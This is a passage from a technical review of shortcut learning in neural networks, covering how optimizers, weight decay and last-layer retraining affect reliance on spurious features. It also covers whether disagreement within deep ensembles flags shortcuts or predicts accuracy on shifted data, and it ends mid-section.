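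Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Rich and the Simple* that the choice of optimizer can change which features a two-layer network uses. One class in their data forms a single cluster and the other forms two, so the best boundary is bent. Gradient descent learns a straight boundary that uses only one coordinate, while a simplified Adam, which uses only the sign of each gradient, learns a bent boundary that uses both. The proof assumes unlimited data and a linear loss.

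They then trained a two-layer network to separate handwritten zeros from ones and twos. Every zero in the training set had a small red patch in the corner, and the other digits had a green one. On test images with the colours swapped, the network reached 66.6% accuracy with SGD and 86% with Adam. A linear model gave the same answer as the SGD network on 95.5% of the test images and as the Adam network on 84%, so the SGD network had learned a rule closer to a linear one.

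Adam's advantage over SGD was much smaller on photographs. Over four runs with a pretrained ResNet50, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 72.0% with SGD and 73.4% with Adam, and on CelebA it was 67.6% and 68.2%. These differences are smaller than the spread between runs. Vasudeva and colleagues tried several learning rates for Adam on these datasets but took SGD's settings from earlier work. On two text datasets, the gaps were 13 and 26 points.

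One of their experiments changed the initial weights themselves. Each input consists of 50 values, each +1 or −1. The shortcut is a single value that matches the label in 90% of the training examples. The core feature is +1 if

$$x_1 + x_1x_2 + \dots + x_1x_2\cdots x_8 \geq 0$$

for eight other values, and −1 otherwise. Vasudeva and colleagues trained a three-layer network at three initialisation scales, which are multiples of a standard one. Afterwards, they refitted the final layer to predict either the core feature or the shortcut, and measured how well its predictions correlated with the true values:

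| Initialisation scale | Core feature, SGD | Core feature, Adam | Shortcut, SGD | Shortcut, Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.75 ± 0.03 | 0.89 ± 0.01 | 0.95 ± 0.04 | 0.40 ± 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.79 ± 0.07 | 0.87 ± 0.03 | 0.77 ± 0.20 | 0.42 ± 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.51 ± 0.08 | 0.87 ± 0.03 | 0.78 ± 0.08 | 0.36 ± 0.06 |

With SGD, the effect of scale isn't monotone. Test accuracy was 95.0%, 96.1% and 89.6% at the three scales, and the core correlation followed the same pattern. The difference between the two smaller scales is within the spread of the five seeds, but the drop at the standard scale is clear. This drop doesn't fit the idea that a larger scale simply protects a network from shortcuts, but Vasudeva and colleagues didn't measure how lazy these networks were, and all three scales may belong to the rich regime.

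Scale also affected the two features differently. At the smallest scale, the SGD network still represented the shortcut almost perfectly, but it learned more of the core feature than at the standard scale. Scale had little effect with Adam. The Adam networks learned the shortcut early and then largely lost it, whereas the SGD networks retained it.

### Weight decay

Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. Truong and Truong (2026), in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, argue that it can make a network abandon a shortcut long after it has fitted the training data. In their account, the network first finds a solution that uses the shortcut and has large weights. Decay then slowly moves it towards a solution that has smaller weights and uses the core feature. The predicted delay is proportional to

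$$\frac{1}{\eta\lambda}\log\frac{V_{\text{shortcut}}}{V_{\text{core}}},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\lambda$ is the strength of the decay and $V$ is the sum of the squared weights in each solution. Doubling the decay should therefore halve the delay.

This argument holds only if the shortcut solution has the larger weights. In the linear models studied by Puli and colleagues and by Bombari and Mondelli, however, a preference for small weights favours the shortcut. Weight decay could therefore push a network toward the shortcut or away from it, depending on the data.

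Truong and Truong tested their prediction on CIFAR-10 photographs with coloured borders. Each class had its own border colour, which appeared on 95% of its training images. They measured accuracy on test images without borders after 200 passes through the training data:

| Strength of decay | Small convolutional network | ResNet18, no normalisation | ResNet18, batch normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
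| Weak | 58–69% | 60.0% | 73.9% |
| Intermediate | 55–58% | 69.8% | 78.1% |
| Strong | 26–44% | 49.5% | 74.7% |

The ranges cover several strengths of decay. The small network was most accurate with weak decay, although Truong and Truong describe intermediate decay as best. Both versions of ResNet18 did best with intermediate decay, though each figure comes from a single run. The delay did not follow the predicted formula.

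Shrinking weights are also poor evidence that a network has abandoned a shortcut. When ResNet18 used a different form of normalisation, the sum of its squared weights fell by 67% from its peak, about as much as with batch normalisation (66%), but its accuracy without borders was only 50.5%.

Weight decay didn't help on the two standard photograph datasets. On Waterbirds, the small network, trained from random weights, had a worst-group accuracy of 7–9% at every strength from 0.0001 to 1. On CelebA, with smiling as the label and blond hair as the shortcut, worst-group accuracy fell from 89.1% to 87.0% as decay increased. But in Barsbey and colleagues' experiments, a penalty on squared weights raised ResNet18's accuracy on Colored-MNIST from 72% to 90%. These studies used different optimisers, networks and shortcuts, so they don't support a general rule about weight decay.

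The strength of the shortcut had a clearer effect. With decay fixed at 0.1, the small network's accuracy on images without borders was 78.2% when the border colour matched the class in half the training images, 74.8% when it matched in 80%, 58.5% when it matched in 95%, and 10.2% (chance) when it always matched.

### Learning a feature and using it

A network can learn a core feature and still follow the shortcut if its final layer gives the shortcut more weight. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested for this by fine-tuning a pretrained ResNet50 on versions of Waterbirds with different shares of matching backgrounds. They then evaluated each fine-tuned network on birds with ordinary backgrounds and on birds against plain grey.

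| Training images | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy, grey backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% matching | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% matching | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% matching | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network trained only on birds with matching backgrounds recognised birds on grey backgrounds almost as well as one trained only on birds on grey. It had learned to recognise the bird, but a conflicting background could override that information. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the network's output for a photograph was close to the sum of its outputs for the bird alone and the background alone. This resembles the linear model of Lim and colleagues.

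The last row shows that low worst-group accuracy does not necessarily mean a network uses a shortcut, since unfamiliar backgrounds can evidently cause errors on their own. A network trained only on grey backgrounds could not have learned to associate water with waterbirds, yet it scored 75.2% on ordinary backgrounds, about the same as the network trained with the 95% shortcut.

To correct the weighting, Kirichenko and colleagues retrain only the final layer. They pass held-out images through the rest of the network, which stays frozen, and fit a new linear classifier to the features it produces. The held-out set contains the same number of images from each combination of label and shortcut, so the shortcut no longer predicts the label. The new classifier's accuracy also measures how much the network learned about the core feature.

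They applied this test to images whose top half shows a handwritten 0 or 1, which is the shortcut, and whose bottom half shows the object to classify. When the digit always matched the label in training, ResNet-20 scored 0% on the worst group. Refitting the final layer still gave high accuracy if the bottom half was another digit or a piece of clothing. It worked much less well for photographs of cars and trucks, which are harder to tell apart. When the shortcut digit conflicted with the label in 1% or 5% of the training images, refitting came close to the best achievable accuracy even for cars and trucks.

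Blacking out the digit is a less reliable test. A zero usually has more white pixels than a one, so the network may treat the empty half as a one and keep using the shortcut.

Vasudeva and colleagues used the same car and truck images to compare optimisers. With 5% conflict images in training, ResNet-18's worst-group accuracy was:

| Optimiser | Original network | Digit blacked out | Final layer refitted |
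|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 0.8% | 1.7% | 71.0% |
| Adam | 14.2% | 20.6% | 84.7% |

The last column shows that the SGD network had learned a good deal about cars and trucks, though less than the Adam network, even though the first column alone suggests it had learned nothing about them. The choice of optimiser therefore affected both what the network learned and how it weighted what it had learned. The 71.0% is well below what Kirichenko and colleagues' result for the same kind of image suggests. The two studies used different networks and training settings, and ordinary training clearly doesn't guarantee good core features.

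Still, ordinary training often learns the non-shortcut features well enough. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, compared ordinary training with group DRO, which uses shortcut labels during training to minimise loss on the worst group. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% with ordinary training and 90.6% with group DRO. After they refitted the final layer on balanced data, the figures were 91.1% and 90%. Across six image and text datasets, no specialised method kept an advantage of more than one or two points over ordinary training after this step. Most of group DRO's benefit therefore came from better weighting of features that ordinary training also learns.

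Architecture and pretraining had larger effects on feature quality, while strong regularisation helped little on most datasets. Networks with higher accuracy on ordinary test data also tended to have higher worst-group accuracy after refitting. With a stronger pretrained network, Izmailov and colleagues reached worst-group accuracies of 97% on Waterbirds and 92% on CelebA.

Pretraining probably explains part of the difference between the Waterbirds and coloured-border results. A ResNet50 pretrained on ImageNet can represent birds before it sees a misleading background. Truong and Truong's small network started from random weights, and when the border always matched the class, it could classify the training images without learning the objects.

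### Known and unknown shortcuts

A planted shortcut lets experimenters establish cause and effect. They can change its strength while keeping everything else the same, as Truong and Truong did with the borders, or remove it at test time, as Kirichenko and colleagues did with the backgrounds. A shortcut already in the photographs, such as gender in CelebA, allows less control, but with labels for it, experimenters can still score each group separately and build balanced sets for refitting.

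A balanced test set detects only the shortcut it was balanced for. A network's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds can still rise if it stops using the background but relies on another unreliable cue that usually accompanies waterbirds. Planted shortcuts, such as a coloured patch or border, also tend to be easy to learn, and a training choice that works against one may not work against another.

The methods often depend on knowing the shortcut. Vasudeva and colleagues chose their photograph and text models by worst-group accuracy on validation data, which an engineer cannot compute for an unnoticed shortcut. Izmailov and colleagues met part of this problem with chest X-rays. In a collection used to train networks to detect a collapsed lung, most of the positive images contain a chest drain, a treatment for the condition. The training images have no labels for the drains, so Izmailov and colleagues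 couldn't apply group DRO to them.

Barsbey and colleagues looked for the effect of unlabelled shortcuts in CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They used heatmaps to estimate how much each network relied on the background, and found that networks trained at high learning rates relied on it less and had better test accuracy. For their example heatmaps from the two CIFAR datasets, they chose images that more than 75% of the high-rate networks but fewer than 25% of the low-rate networks classified correctly, so the examples only show cases where the high learning rate had already helped. The measurements across each dataset are better evidence, but the background can also be informative when a network is in use, so relying on it less doesn't necessarily mean relying less on a shortcut.

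## Controlled experiments on ensembles trained with planted shortcuts

In some experiments with planted shortcuts, all ensemble members settled on a shortcut that was much easier to learn than any other feature. In others, they split between features that were about equally easy to learn. Disagreement also depends on the test image. Members that all learned the same shortcut may disagree about an image that lacks it, but agree on the wrong answer when the shortcut is present and misleading.

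### Coloured digits and an unseen zero

Wimmer and colleagues trained ensembles of three small convolutional networks on 10,000 handwritten digits, without encouraging the members to disagree. They grouped the digits into three classes (1 to 3, 4 to 6 and 7 to 9), so the core feature is the digit's shape. For the shortcut, they gave each class its own colour (red, green or blue) and applied it either to the whole image or to a single pixel in the top left corner. The shortcut appeared in 50%, 95% or 100% of the training images. The rest stayed black and white, so no training image had another class's colour.

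The main test used black-and-white images of the digit 0, a digit the networks had never seen. No class is correct for a zero, so the test only shows whether the ensemble flags the input as unfamiliar. For each image, the researchers computed the members' mutual information, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average entropy of their predictions, which is high when individual members are unsure. They also measured accuracy on black-and-white images of the familiar digits.

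| Shortcut in training | Accuracy on familiar digits without the shortcut | Predictions for the zeros |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | Varying doubt and disagreement |
| Colour, 50% of images | 95% | Some additional conflict |
| Colour, 95% | 67% | Mostly confident and conflicting |
| Colour, 100% | 41% | Almost all confident and conflicting |
| Pixel, 50% | 87% | Much the same as with no shortcut |
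| Pixel, 95% | 67% | Some confident conflict |
| Pixel, 100% | 68% | Conflict at first, more agreement later |

With a strong colour shortcut, each ensemble member assigned nearly all its probability to one class when shown a zero, but the members predicted different classes. Without a shortcut, the members' confidence was lower by varying amounts, and they rarely disagreed completely about a zero. Disagreement was therefore a weaker sign that a zero was unfamiliar in the ensemble trained without a shortcut, even though that ensemble was the most accurate.

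The late agreement in the last row has no clear explanation. Accuracy on the familiar digits rose from 56% to 68% at around the same stage of training, which might mean that some members had learned more about shape. But these figures are averages over three runs, with a standard error of up to 11 percentage points.

Wimmer and colleagues say the conflict affects most of the zeros, but their plots cover only the 20% of predictions with the lowest confidence. If three members each picked a class at random with full confidence, all three would differ on 22% of the images. The average prediction is least confident on those images, so random picks alone could produce all the conflict shown in the plots. The comparison with the ensemble trained without a shortcut is still informative, because that ensemble's least confident predictions look quite different. Ensembles of five members also conflicted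 strongly after training with the colour shortcut.

### Ignorance and conflict

With this experiment, Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann wanted to reconcile two views of when uncertainty about the right model is greatest. Suppose someone has to predict a coin toss without knowing whether the coin is fair. In the first view, called ignorance, uncertainty is greatest when every probability of heads from 0 to 1 seems equally plausible to them. In the second, called conflict, it is greatest when they know the coin always lands the same way but don't know which way.

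Mutual information follows the second reading. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, calculated a mutual information of 0.28 for the ignorant belief and 1.00, the maximum, for the conflicting one, although the average prediction is 50% heads in both cases. They object that someone who knows the coin always lands the same way knows more than someone who knows nothing, so a measure of missing knowledge shouldn't be higher for the first person.

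Their experiments also show that ensemble members can lack information without disagreeing. Shrinking digit images and CIFAR-10 photographs to about 3 by 3 pixels made the accuracy of ten-member ensembles collapse, but mutual information stayed very low. It was also fairly low for ensembles trained on 1% of the data. In both cases, the uncertainty was mainly within each member's predictions.

In the later paper, Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann argue that both readings are valid in different situations, and that shortcuts produce conflict. They reason that images and labels have only one true relationship, so if members make conflicting predictions, at most one can have found it and the others must be following spurious patterns.

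The members could have disagreed without having learned different patterns. When colour marked every training image, accuracy on uncoloured digits fell to 41%, close to the 33% expected from guessing, so the networks had learned little apart from colour. The training data don't determine what a colour-based rule should predict for an image with no class colour, so small random differences between members could decide the answer. The same ensembles had high mutual information on uncoloured images of familiar digits, which suggests that the missing colour caused much of the disagreement and that an unfamiliar shape was not essential.

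Testing a red zero would help distinguish the two explanations, but the published tests include only uncoloured zeros. If every member relies on colour, all three should confidently assign a red zero to the class of 1 to 3, and mutual information should be close to 0. The linear example above, with one shortcut and one core feature, had the same asymmetry, in that members disagreed more when the shortcut was missing than when it was misleading.

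Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann caution that ambiguous or contradictory training data might also lead ensemble members to conflicting answers. They expect such data to make each member less confident too. This would limit mutual information, because mutual information and the members' average entropy can add up to at most 1 on their scale. Conflict between confident members is therefore stronger, though not conclusive, evidence of a shortcut than disagreement in general.

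The second caveat, which is more damaging for anyone who wants to use disagreement as a warning, is that members may all learn the same rule from the shortcut and so not disagree. Low disagreement doesn't identify a shortcut either. In *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, which planted no shortcut, members had different weights but computed nearly the same function, and they kept agreeing when a shift in the data increased their errors.

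### Misleading backgrounds

Hidayat (2026), in *When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested ensembles on images with a misleading shortcut. The study is a bachelor's thesis from Delft University of Technology, but it includes more repetitions than many published experiments. Most of its results average 20 runs, covering five versions of the dataset.

Each image shows a handwritten digit as a black silhouette on a CIFAR-10 photograph. Each digit has from 1 to 64 background photographs, none of which it shares with another digit. A network can therefore classify all the training images by memorising the backgrounds. Memorising them becomes harder as the number of photographs grows, so Hidayat could vary the difficulty of the shortcut without changing how well it predicts the label.

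One OOD test kept the familiar photographs but shuffled which digits they appeared with, producing mostly conflict images. The other used new photographs, so the shortcut was missing. The main experiments trained a small convolutional network with squared error.

| Photographs per digit | Training loss | Test backgrounds | Accuracy of one network | Accuracy of eight-member ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
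| 4 | Squared error | Familiar, shuffled | 37.5% | 42.1% |
| 4 | Squared error | New | 45.7% | 67.6% |
| 8 | Squared error | Familiar, shuffled | 71.3% | 88.4% |
| 8 | Cross-entropy | Familiar, shuffled | 38.2% | 37.3% |

(The cross-entropy figures are calculated from the reported differences between the two losses.)

With the fewest photographs per digit, nearly all predictions matched the misleading background, and adding members made no difference. With 32 or more, a single network was already over 91% accurate, so an ensemble could improve little on it. The ensemble helped most at intermediate numbers of photographs, when the shortcut and the digit's shape were probably closer in difficulty. This fits the rule that Allen-Zhu and Li derived for networks that learn one of two features, in which the random initialization matters only if the features are about equally strong.

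With four photographs per digit, the ensemble gained 22 points on new backgrounds but fewer than 5 on misleading ones. Members evidently shared more mistakes when familiar backgrounds were paired with the wrong digit. The comparison is imperfect because new photographs also change the images in other ways.

Hidayat also measured the follow rate, which is how often the prediction matched the digit that normally went with the background. With eight photographs per digit, it fell from 26.9% for one network to 16.3% for an ensemble of eight. The ensemble's accuracy and follow rate add up to more than 100%, so some shuffled images must have kept a matching background. A random shuffle would leave about a tenth of them matching, so even a perfect digit classifier would have a follow rate of about 10%. The ensemble therefore removed a larger share of the avoidable background-following than the raw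 rates suggest.

The thesis doesn't measure disagreement between members, so it cannot show whether some relied on shape and others on the background. It does provide indirect evidence that they differed. When Hidayat formed smaller ensembles from random subsets of the eight members, accuracy varied most at intermediate numbers of photographs, where ensembling also helped most.

The result depends on the loss function. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, the ensemble did no better than a single network when there were eight photographs per digit, and its largest gain at any number of photographs was 5.3 points. Gradient starvation, in which a shortcut slows the learning of other features, may explain part of the difference from squared error. But Hidayat used one fixed training recipe with a learning rate of 1.0, which may suit squared error better.

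Larger networks followed the backgrounds for longer. With eight photographs per digit, a network with nearly three times as many weights was only 13.0% accurate on the shuffled test. With 16 photographs per digit, a pair of these networks scored 25 points lower than one deeper network with about as many weights as the pair. That comparison is uncertain because it excludes runs that failed to learn the ordinary task, including 6 of the 20 for the smaller architecture.

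### One dominant feature or many equal ones

Two other experiments changed the number of easy features directly. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) used artificial inputs in which each coordinate is a separate feature. In one dataset, every coordinate predicted the label perfectly and was equally complex, with the label alternating across five bands of the coordinate's values. Small networks trained from different random starts relied on different coordinates. Each network was about 75% accurate on test data. Ensembles of five were about 15 percentage points more accurate, and ensembles of ten about 20.

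The other dataset had one simple but noisy coordinate, which a network could use with a single threshold, and many complex coordinates without noise. Every network relied on the simple coordinate, so the members misclassified the same inputs, and accuracy stayed at 75% with three, five or ten members. The simple coordinate isn't strictly a shortcut, since it was just as reliable in the test data, but the experiment shows how a shared preference for one feature removes the benefit of an ensemble.

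This preference persisted when the researchers multiplied the initial weights of single networks by factors from 0.1 to 10. They used related data with a noise-free simple coordinate, and all the networks still relied on that coordinate alone. Starting from a network that had already learned the complex coordinates did make the simple one less dominant, so what the initial weights encoded mattered more than their scale.

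Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization*, found the same contrast with colour shortcuts. They added 32 coloured patches to each handwritten digit. In training, each patch had a fixed colour for each of the ten digits, so any patch was enough to identify the digit. In a second dataset, all 32 patches had the same colour and formed a single shortcut. At test time, each shortcut had an 80% chance of taking a random colour:

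| Members | Accuracy with 32 separate shortcuts | Accuracy with one shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.3% | 27.9% |
| 2 | 56.0% | 27.8% |
| 4 | 62.0% | 27.8% |
| 8 | 63.5% | 27.7% |
| 16 | 64.9% | 27.8% |

A rule that used only the single colour would score 28%, because the colour indicates the correct class in the 20% of images where it stays the same and, by chance, in a tenth of the rest. The networks scored almost exactly this, and an ensemble of sixteen did no better than one network. With separate patches, each network relied on its own subset of them. Lin and colleagues confirmed this by blacking out one patch at a time and measuring the change in each network's predictions.

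An ensemble can therefore become more accurate without its members learning more about the core feature. Lin and colleagues give the example of a dog with brown fur standing on grass. One network associates grass with cows and assigns scores of 0.4 to dog, 0.6 to cow and 0 to camel. Another associates brown fur with camels and assigns 0.4, 0 and 0.6. Both are wrong, but their average is 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, which favours dog. This works because the two shortcuts point to different wrong classes. If there were only two classes, or if the shortcuts all pointed to the same wrong class, the average would be wrong too.

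### Game agents that use different colours

A similar split occurs in agents that learn a game from rewards. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained more than 1,000 agents to find an object in a small maze, using only the pixels on the screen. They didn't combine the agents into ensembles, but agents in each group had the same architecture and training procedure and differed only in random seed, which changed both the training mazes and the initial weights.

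In the main experiments, the researchers trained groups of 100 agents to reach a yellow line. The screen represents yellow as red plus green, so an agent can find the line through either colour channel. The researchers then placed a red line and a green line in the maze, on a black background. Roughly equal numbers of agents preferred red and green, though many had no strong preference. Both channels had worked equally well during training, so training did not determine which one an agent would use.

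An agent's preference between the red and green lines also explained much of what looked like a preference for colour over shape. When the options were a red line and a yellow gem, most agents went to the gem, and the preference between the red and green lines accounted for 56% of the variation in how often an agent did so. A red line on a black background is invisible in the green channel, while a yellow gem is visible in both the red and green channels.

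With textured backgrounds, the agents' choices depended more on the test line's colour. Most still preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but many preferred a green line to the gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek attribute this to the textures, which contain unequal amounts of red, green and blue and so make the object easier to see in some channels than in others. The difference between red and green lines largely disappeared on black backgrounds. However, colour channels don't fully explain the agents' choices, because agents trained to reach a red line, which is visible in only one channel, still split about evenly between a yellow line and a red gem.

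The largest group, 512 agents trained to reach a white line, was mainly useful for finding rare exceptions. The researchers tested each agent on 11 pairs of objects, with 1,000 mazes per pair. Only one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while moving through the maze efficiently. At that rate, a five-member ensemble would have about a 1% chance of including such an agent.

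## Observations of identically trained networks on natural images

Without a planted shortcut, researchers usually don't know which images are conflict images, so they can only compare networks by their accuracy, predictions and internal features. Networks that differ only in random seed have nearly equal accuracy on ordinary test images, but their accuracy can vary much more on corrupted or unfamiliar ones. The number of ordinary images on which two of these networks disagree is often close to the number each gets wrong, but it is lower when they share many mistakes.

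### Equal test scores, unequal stress tests

A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce networks that do equally well on ordinary test data but behave differently elsewhere. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes a search for this problem in ImageNet classifiers. The researchers trained 50 ResNet-50s with different random seeds, and fine-tuned a larger network, BiT, 30 times from the same pretrained weights, with different seeds and three initialisation schemes. They tested all the networks on corrupted ImageNet photographs and on ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual positions and settings.

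| Test images | ResNet-50 accuracy | Standard deviation (points) | BiT accuracy | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 | 86.2% | 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 | 55.5% | 0.8 |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 | 46.2% | 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 | 51.5% | 0.8 |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 | 72.3% | 0.2 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 | 52.0% | 0.5 |

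The ResNet-50s' accuracy varied more than twenty times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. A network's accuracy on ordinary images also poorly predicted its accuracy on corrupted ones. Pretraining made BiT far more accurate but did not remove the variation.

Even the small variation on ordinary images is mostly noise from the choice of test images, as Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, showed with 60,000 small ResNets trained on CIFAR-10. Their test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.149 percentage points. But when Jordan split the test set in half, the best quarter of networks on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other. To estimate how much the networks' accuracy would vary on an unlimited supply of similar images, he used

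$$\hat\sigma^2 = \frac{n}{n-1}\left(V - \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)\right),$$

where $V$ is the variance of the test error across networks, $n$ is the number of test images and $\varepsilon_i$ is the share of networks that misclassify image $i$. The sum gives the variance that would remain if errors on different images were unrelated. Subtracting it left a standard deviation of only 0.033 points.

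For 1,000 ResNet-18s trained on ImageNet, the same estimate was 0.034 points on ordinary images, 0.071 on a newer collection intended to match ImageNet, and 0.257 on sketches. With that much variation on sketches, a group of fifty networks will typically include two whose accuracy differs by more than one point. Jordan doesn't explain why the variation is larger on shifted data.

His CIFAR-10 results are hard to reconcile with the idea that each network learns its own features. If some networks recognised cars by their wheels and others by their headlights, as in the theory of Allen-Zhu and Li, a network that relied on wheels should misclassify many front views. But whether a network misclassified one image was almost unrelated to whether it misclassified another. Only five pairs of test images departed from independence by more than two percentage points. Either the networks' features differ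 less than the theory suggests, or each difference affects few images. On sketches, errors do tend to occur together, as they would if some networks relied more than others on a cue that sketches lack.

Training choices can also change how much networks differ at the same average accuracy. Jordan lowered accuracy to about 87.5% either by removing 80% of the training images or by removing data augmentation, which randomly flips, shifts and partly covers the images during training. Removing augmentation produced 3.5 times as much variance between runs as removing images. A large ensemble of the networks trained without augmentation reached 91.2% accuracy, compared with 89.8% for an ensemble of those trained on fewer images.

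### When disagreement matches the error rate

Two networks agree when both are right or when both choose the same wrong label. For two equally accurate networks, it follows that

$$\text{agreement} - \text{accuracy} = P(\text{same wrong label}) - P(\text{only the first is right}).$$

The disagreement rate therefore equals the test error when the two probabilities on the right are equal. If the networks make the same mistake more often than this equality requires, the disagreement rate is lower than the test error.

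Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, found that the two probabilities are often close. In principle, two networks with an error rate of 34% could disagree on anything from 0% to 68% of the images. The researchers trained ResNet18s on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and varied what differed between the two networks in a pair:

| Difference between the networks | Test error | Disagreement |
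|---|---|---|
| Training images and initial weights | 33.6% | 34.8% |
| Training images only | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Initial weights only | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of the training images only | 33.5% | 30.2% |

The networks in the last two rows are most like a deep ensemble, whose members all train on the same images. Their disagreement rate was about three percentage points below their error rate, so they shared somewhat more mistakes.

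Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues attribute the match between disagreement and error to calibration. They call an ensemble calibrated if, among the images that a share $q$ of its members assign to a class, a share $q$ belong to that class. Suppose there are two classes, A and B, and 80% of members label each image in some group as A. Two randomly chosen members then disagree with probability $2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2$, or 32%. If the ensemble is calibrated, 80% of the images are A, and members get these wrong 20% of the time. The other 20% are B, and members get these wrong 80% of the time, so the overall error rate is $0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.8$, which is also 32%.

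This equality fails when ensemble members share a shortcut. If every member calls a landbird on water a waterbird, disagreement on such images is 0% and the error rate is 100%. Such conflict images are usually rare, so the equality can hold on ordinary test data and still fail badly on the images where a warning matters most.

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the argument is circular in practice. Checking whether an ensemble is calibrated on new data requires labels, and anyone who has labels can measure the error directly. Calibration also can't be assumed. They tested 25 wide ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 and found that calibration worsened as they included images on which the networks disagreed more. Calibration was worse still on CINIC-10, which adds ImageNet photographs of the same classes. Test error still rose almost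 linearly with disagreement, which the calibration measures do not explain.

Disagreement between networks still matches their error rate under some shifts in the data. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues trained pairs of ResNet50s on one of four kinds of image (photographs, art, cartoons or sketches) and tested them on the others. For pretrained networks, disagreement was close to the error rate except in those trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches, or trained on sketches and tested on photographs.

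ObjectNet is a clear failure. The figures in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* give a minimum for how often two networks chose the same wrong label, because agreement can exceed accuracy only through shared mistakes:

| Networks | Test images | Error | Disagreement | Same wrong label, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 24.1% | 16.0% | 8.1% |
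| ResNet-50 | ObjectNet | 74.1% | 50.9% | 23.2% |
| BiT | ImageNet | 13.8% | 6.4% | 7.4% |
| BiT | ObjectNet | 48.0% | 25.3% | 22.7% |

Disagreement rose sharply on ObjectNet, so it gave some warning. But on more than a fifth of the images, two networks with different seeds made the same mistake. Shared shortcuts could be one reason, along with objects that look alike and photographs that could reasonably have several labels.

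### Agreement under a shift in the data

Disagreement can help to predict accuracy on shifted data even where it doesn't equal the error rate. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, compared hundreds of networks with many different architectures. On several benchmarks, a network's accuracy on ordinary data determines its accuracy on shifted data almost exactly, through the linear relationship

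$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{Acc}_{\text{OOD}}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{Acc}_{\text{ID}}) + b,$$

where ID means ordinary test data and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Baek and colleagues found that agreement between pairs of networks follows nearly the same line, with almost the same $a$ and $b$. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so an engineer can estimate the line from unlabelled images and then use it to predict accuracy.

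For CIFAR-10 photographs with artificial fog, for example, the accuracy line has $a = 0.834$ and $b = -0.228$, while the agreement line has $a = 0.870$ and $b = -0.239$. For a network with 95% accuracy on ordinary images, the accuracy line gives 87.4% in fog and the agreement line gives 88.3%.

The method works less well when accuracy does not follow a line. The last two columns of the table below show the average error, in percentage points, of Baek and colleagues' accuracy predictions from the agreement line and from the raw disagreement rate.

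| Shifted data | Fit of accuracy line ($R^2$) | Fit of agreement line ($R^2$) | Error using the line | Error using raw disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with fog | 0.995 | 0.996 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.997 | 0.993 | 2.1 | 6.7 |
| Satellite images | 0.998 | 0.995 | 1.3 | 9.0 |
| Tissue from other hospitals | 0.263 | 0.226 | 5.5 | 6.8 |
| Wildlife cameras | 0.738 | 0.424 | 5.0 | 7.4 |

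On the tissue and wildlife images, the agreement line fits poorly. This is a sign that the prediction is unreliable, and checking the fit also requires no labels.

The method also needs agreement to fall when accuracy falls. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) reports that this condition often fails for pretrained networks. The researchers kept the image network CLIP frozen and trained only a linear classifier on its features. They varied either the classifier's initial weights, the order of the data or the choice of training images. Only different initial weights reliably made the agreement line match the accuracy line. In the other two cases, members agreed nearly as often on shifted images as on ordinary ones, although their accuracy dropped. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the average relative error of the predicted accuracy was 14.6% with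 different initial weights, 37.0% with different data orders and 35.9% with different training images. For networks trained from scratch, all three sources of variation worked.

Because CLIP was frozen, all members had the same features and could differ only in how they weighted them. The initial weights probably have an effect like the one in Young's linear model, where training leaves part of each member's random initialization unchanged. Disagreement can therefore track accuracy even when no member has learned a feature that the others lack.

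### The interaction tensor

In *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features*, Jiang, Baek and Kolter (2023) looked inside 20 ResNet18s to see whether they had learned different features. They trained each network on a random 45,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, so the networks differed slightly in data as well as in seed.

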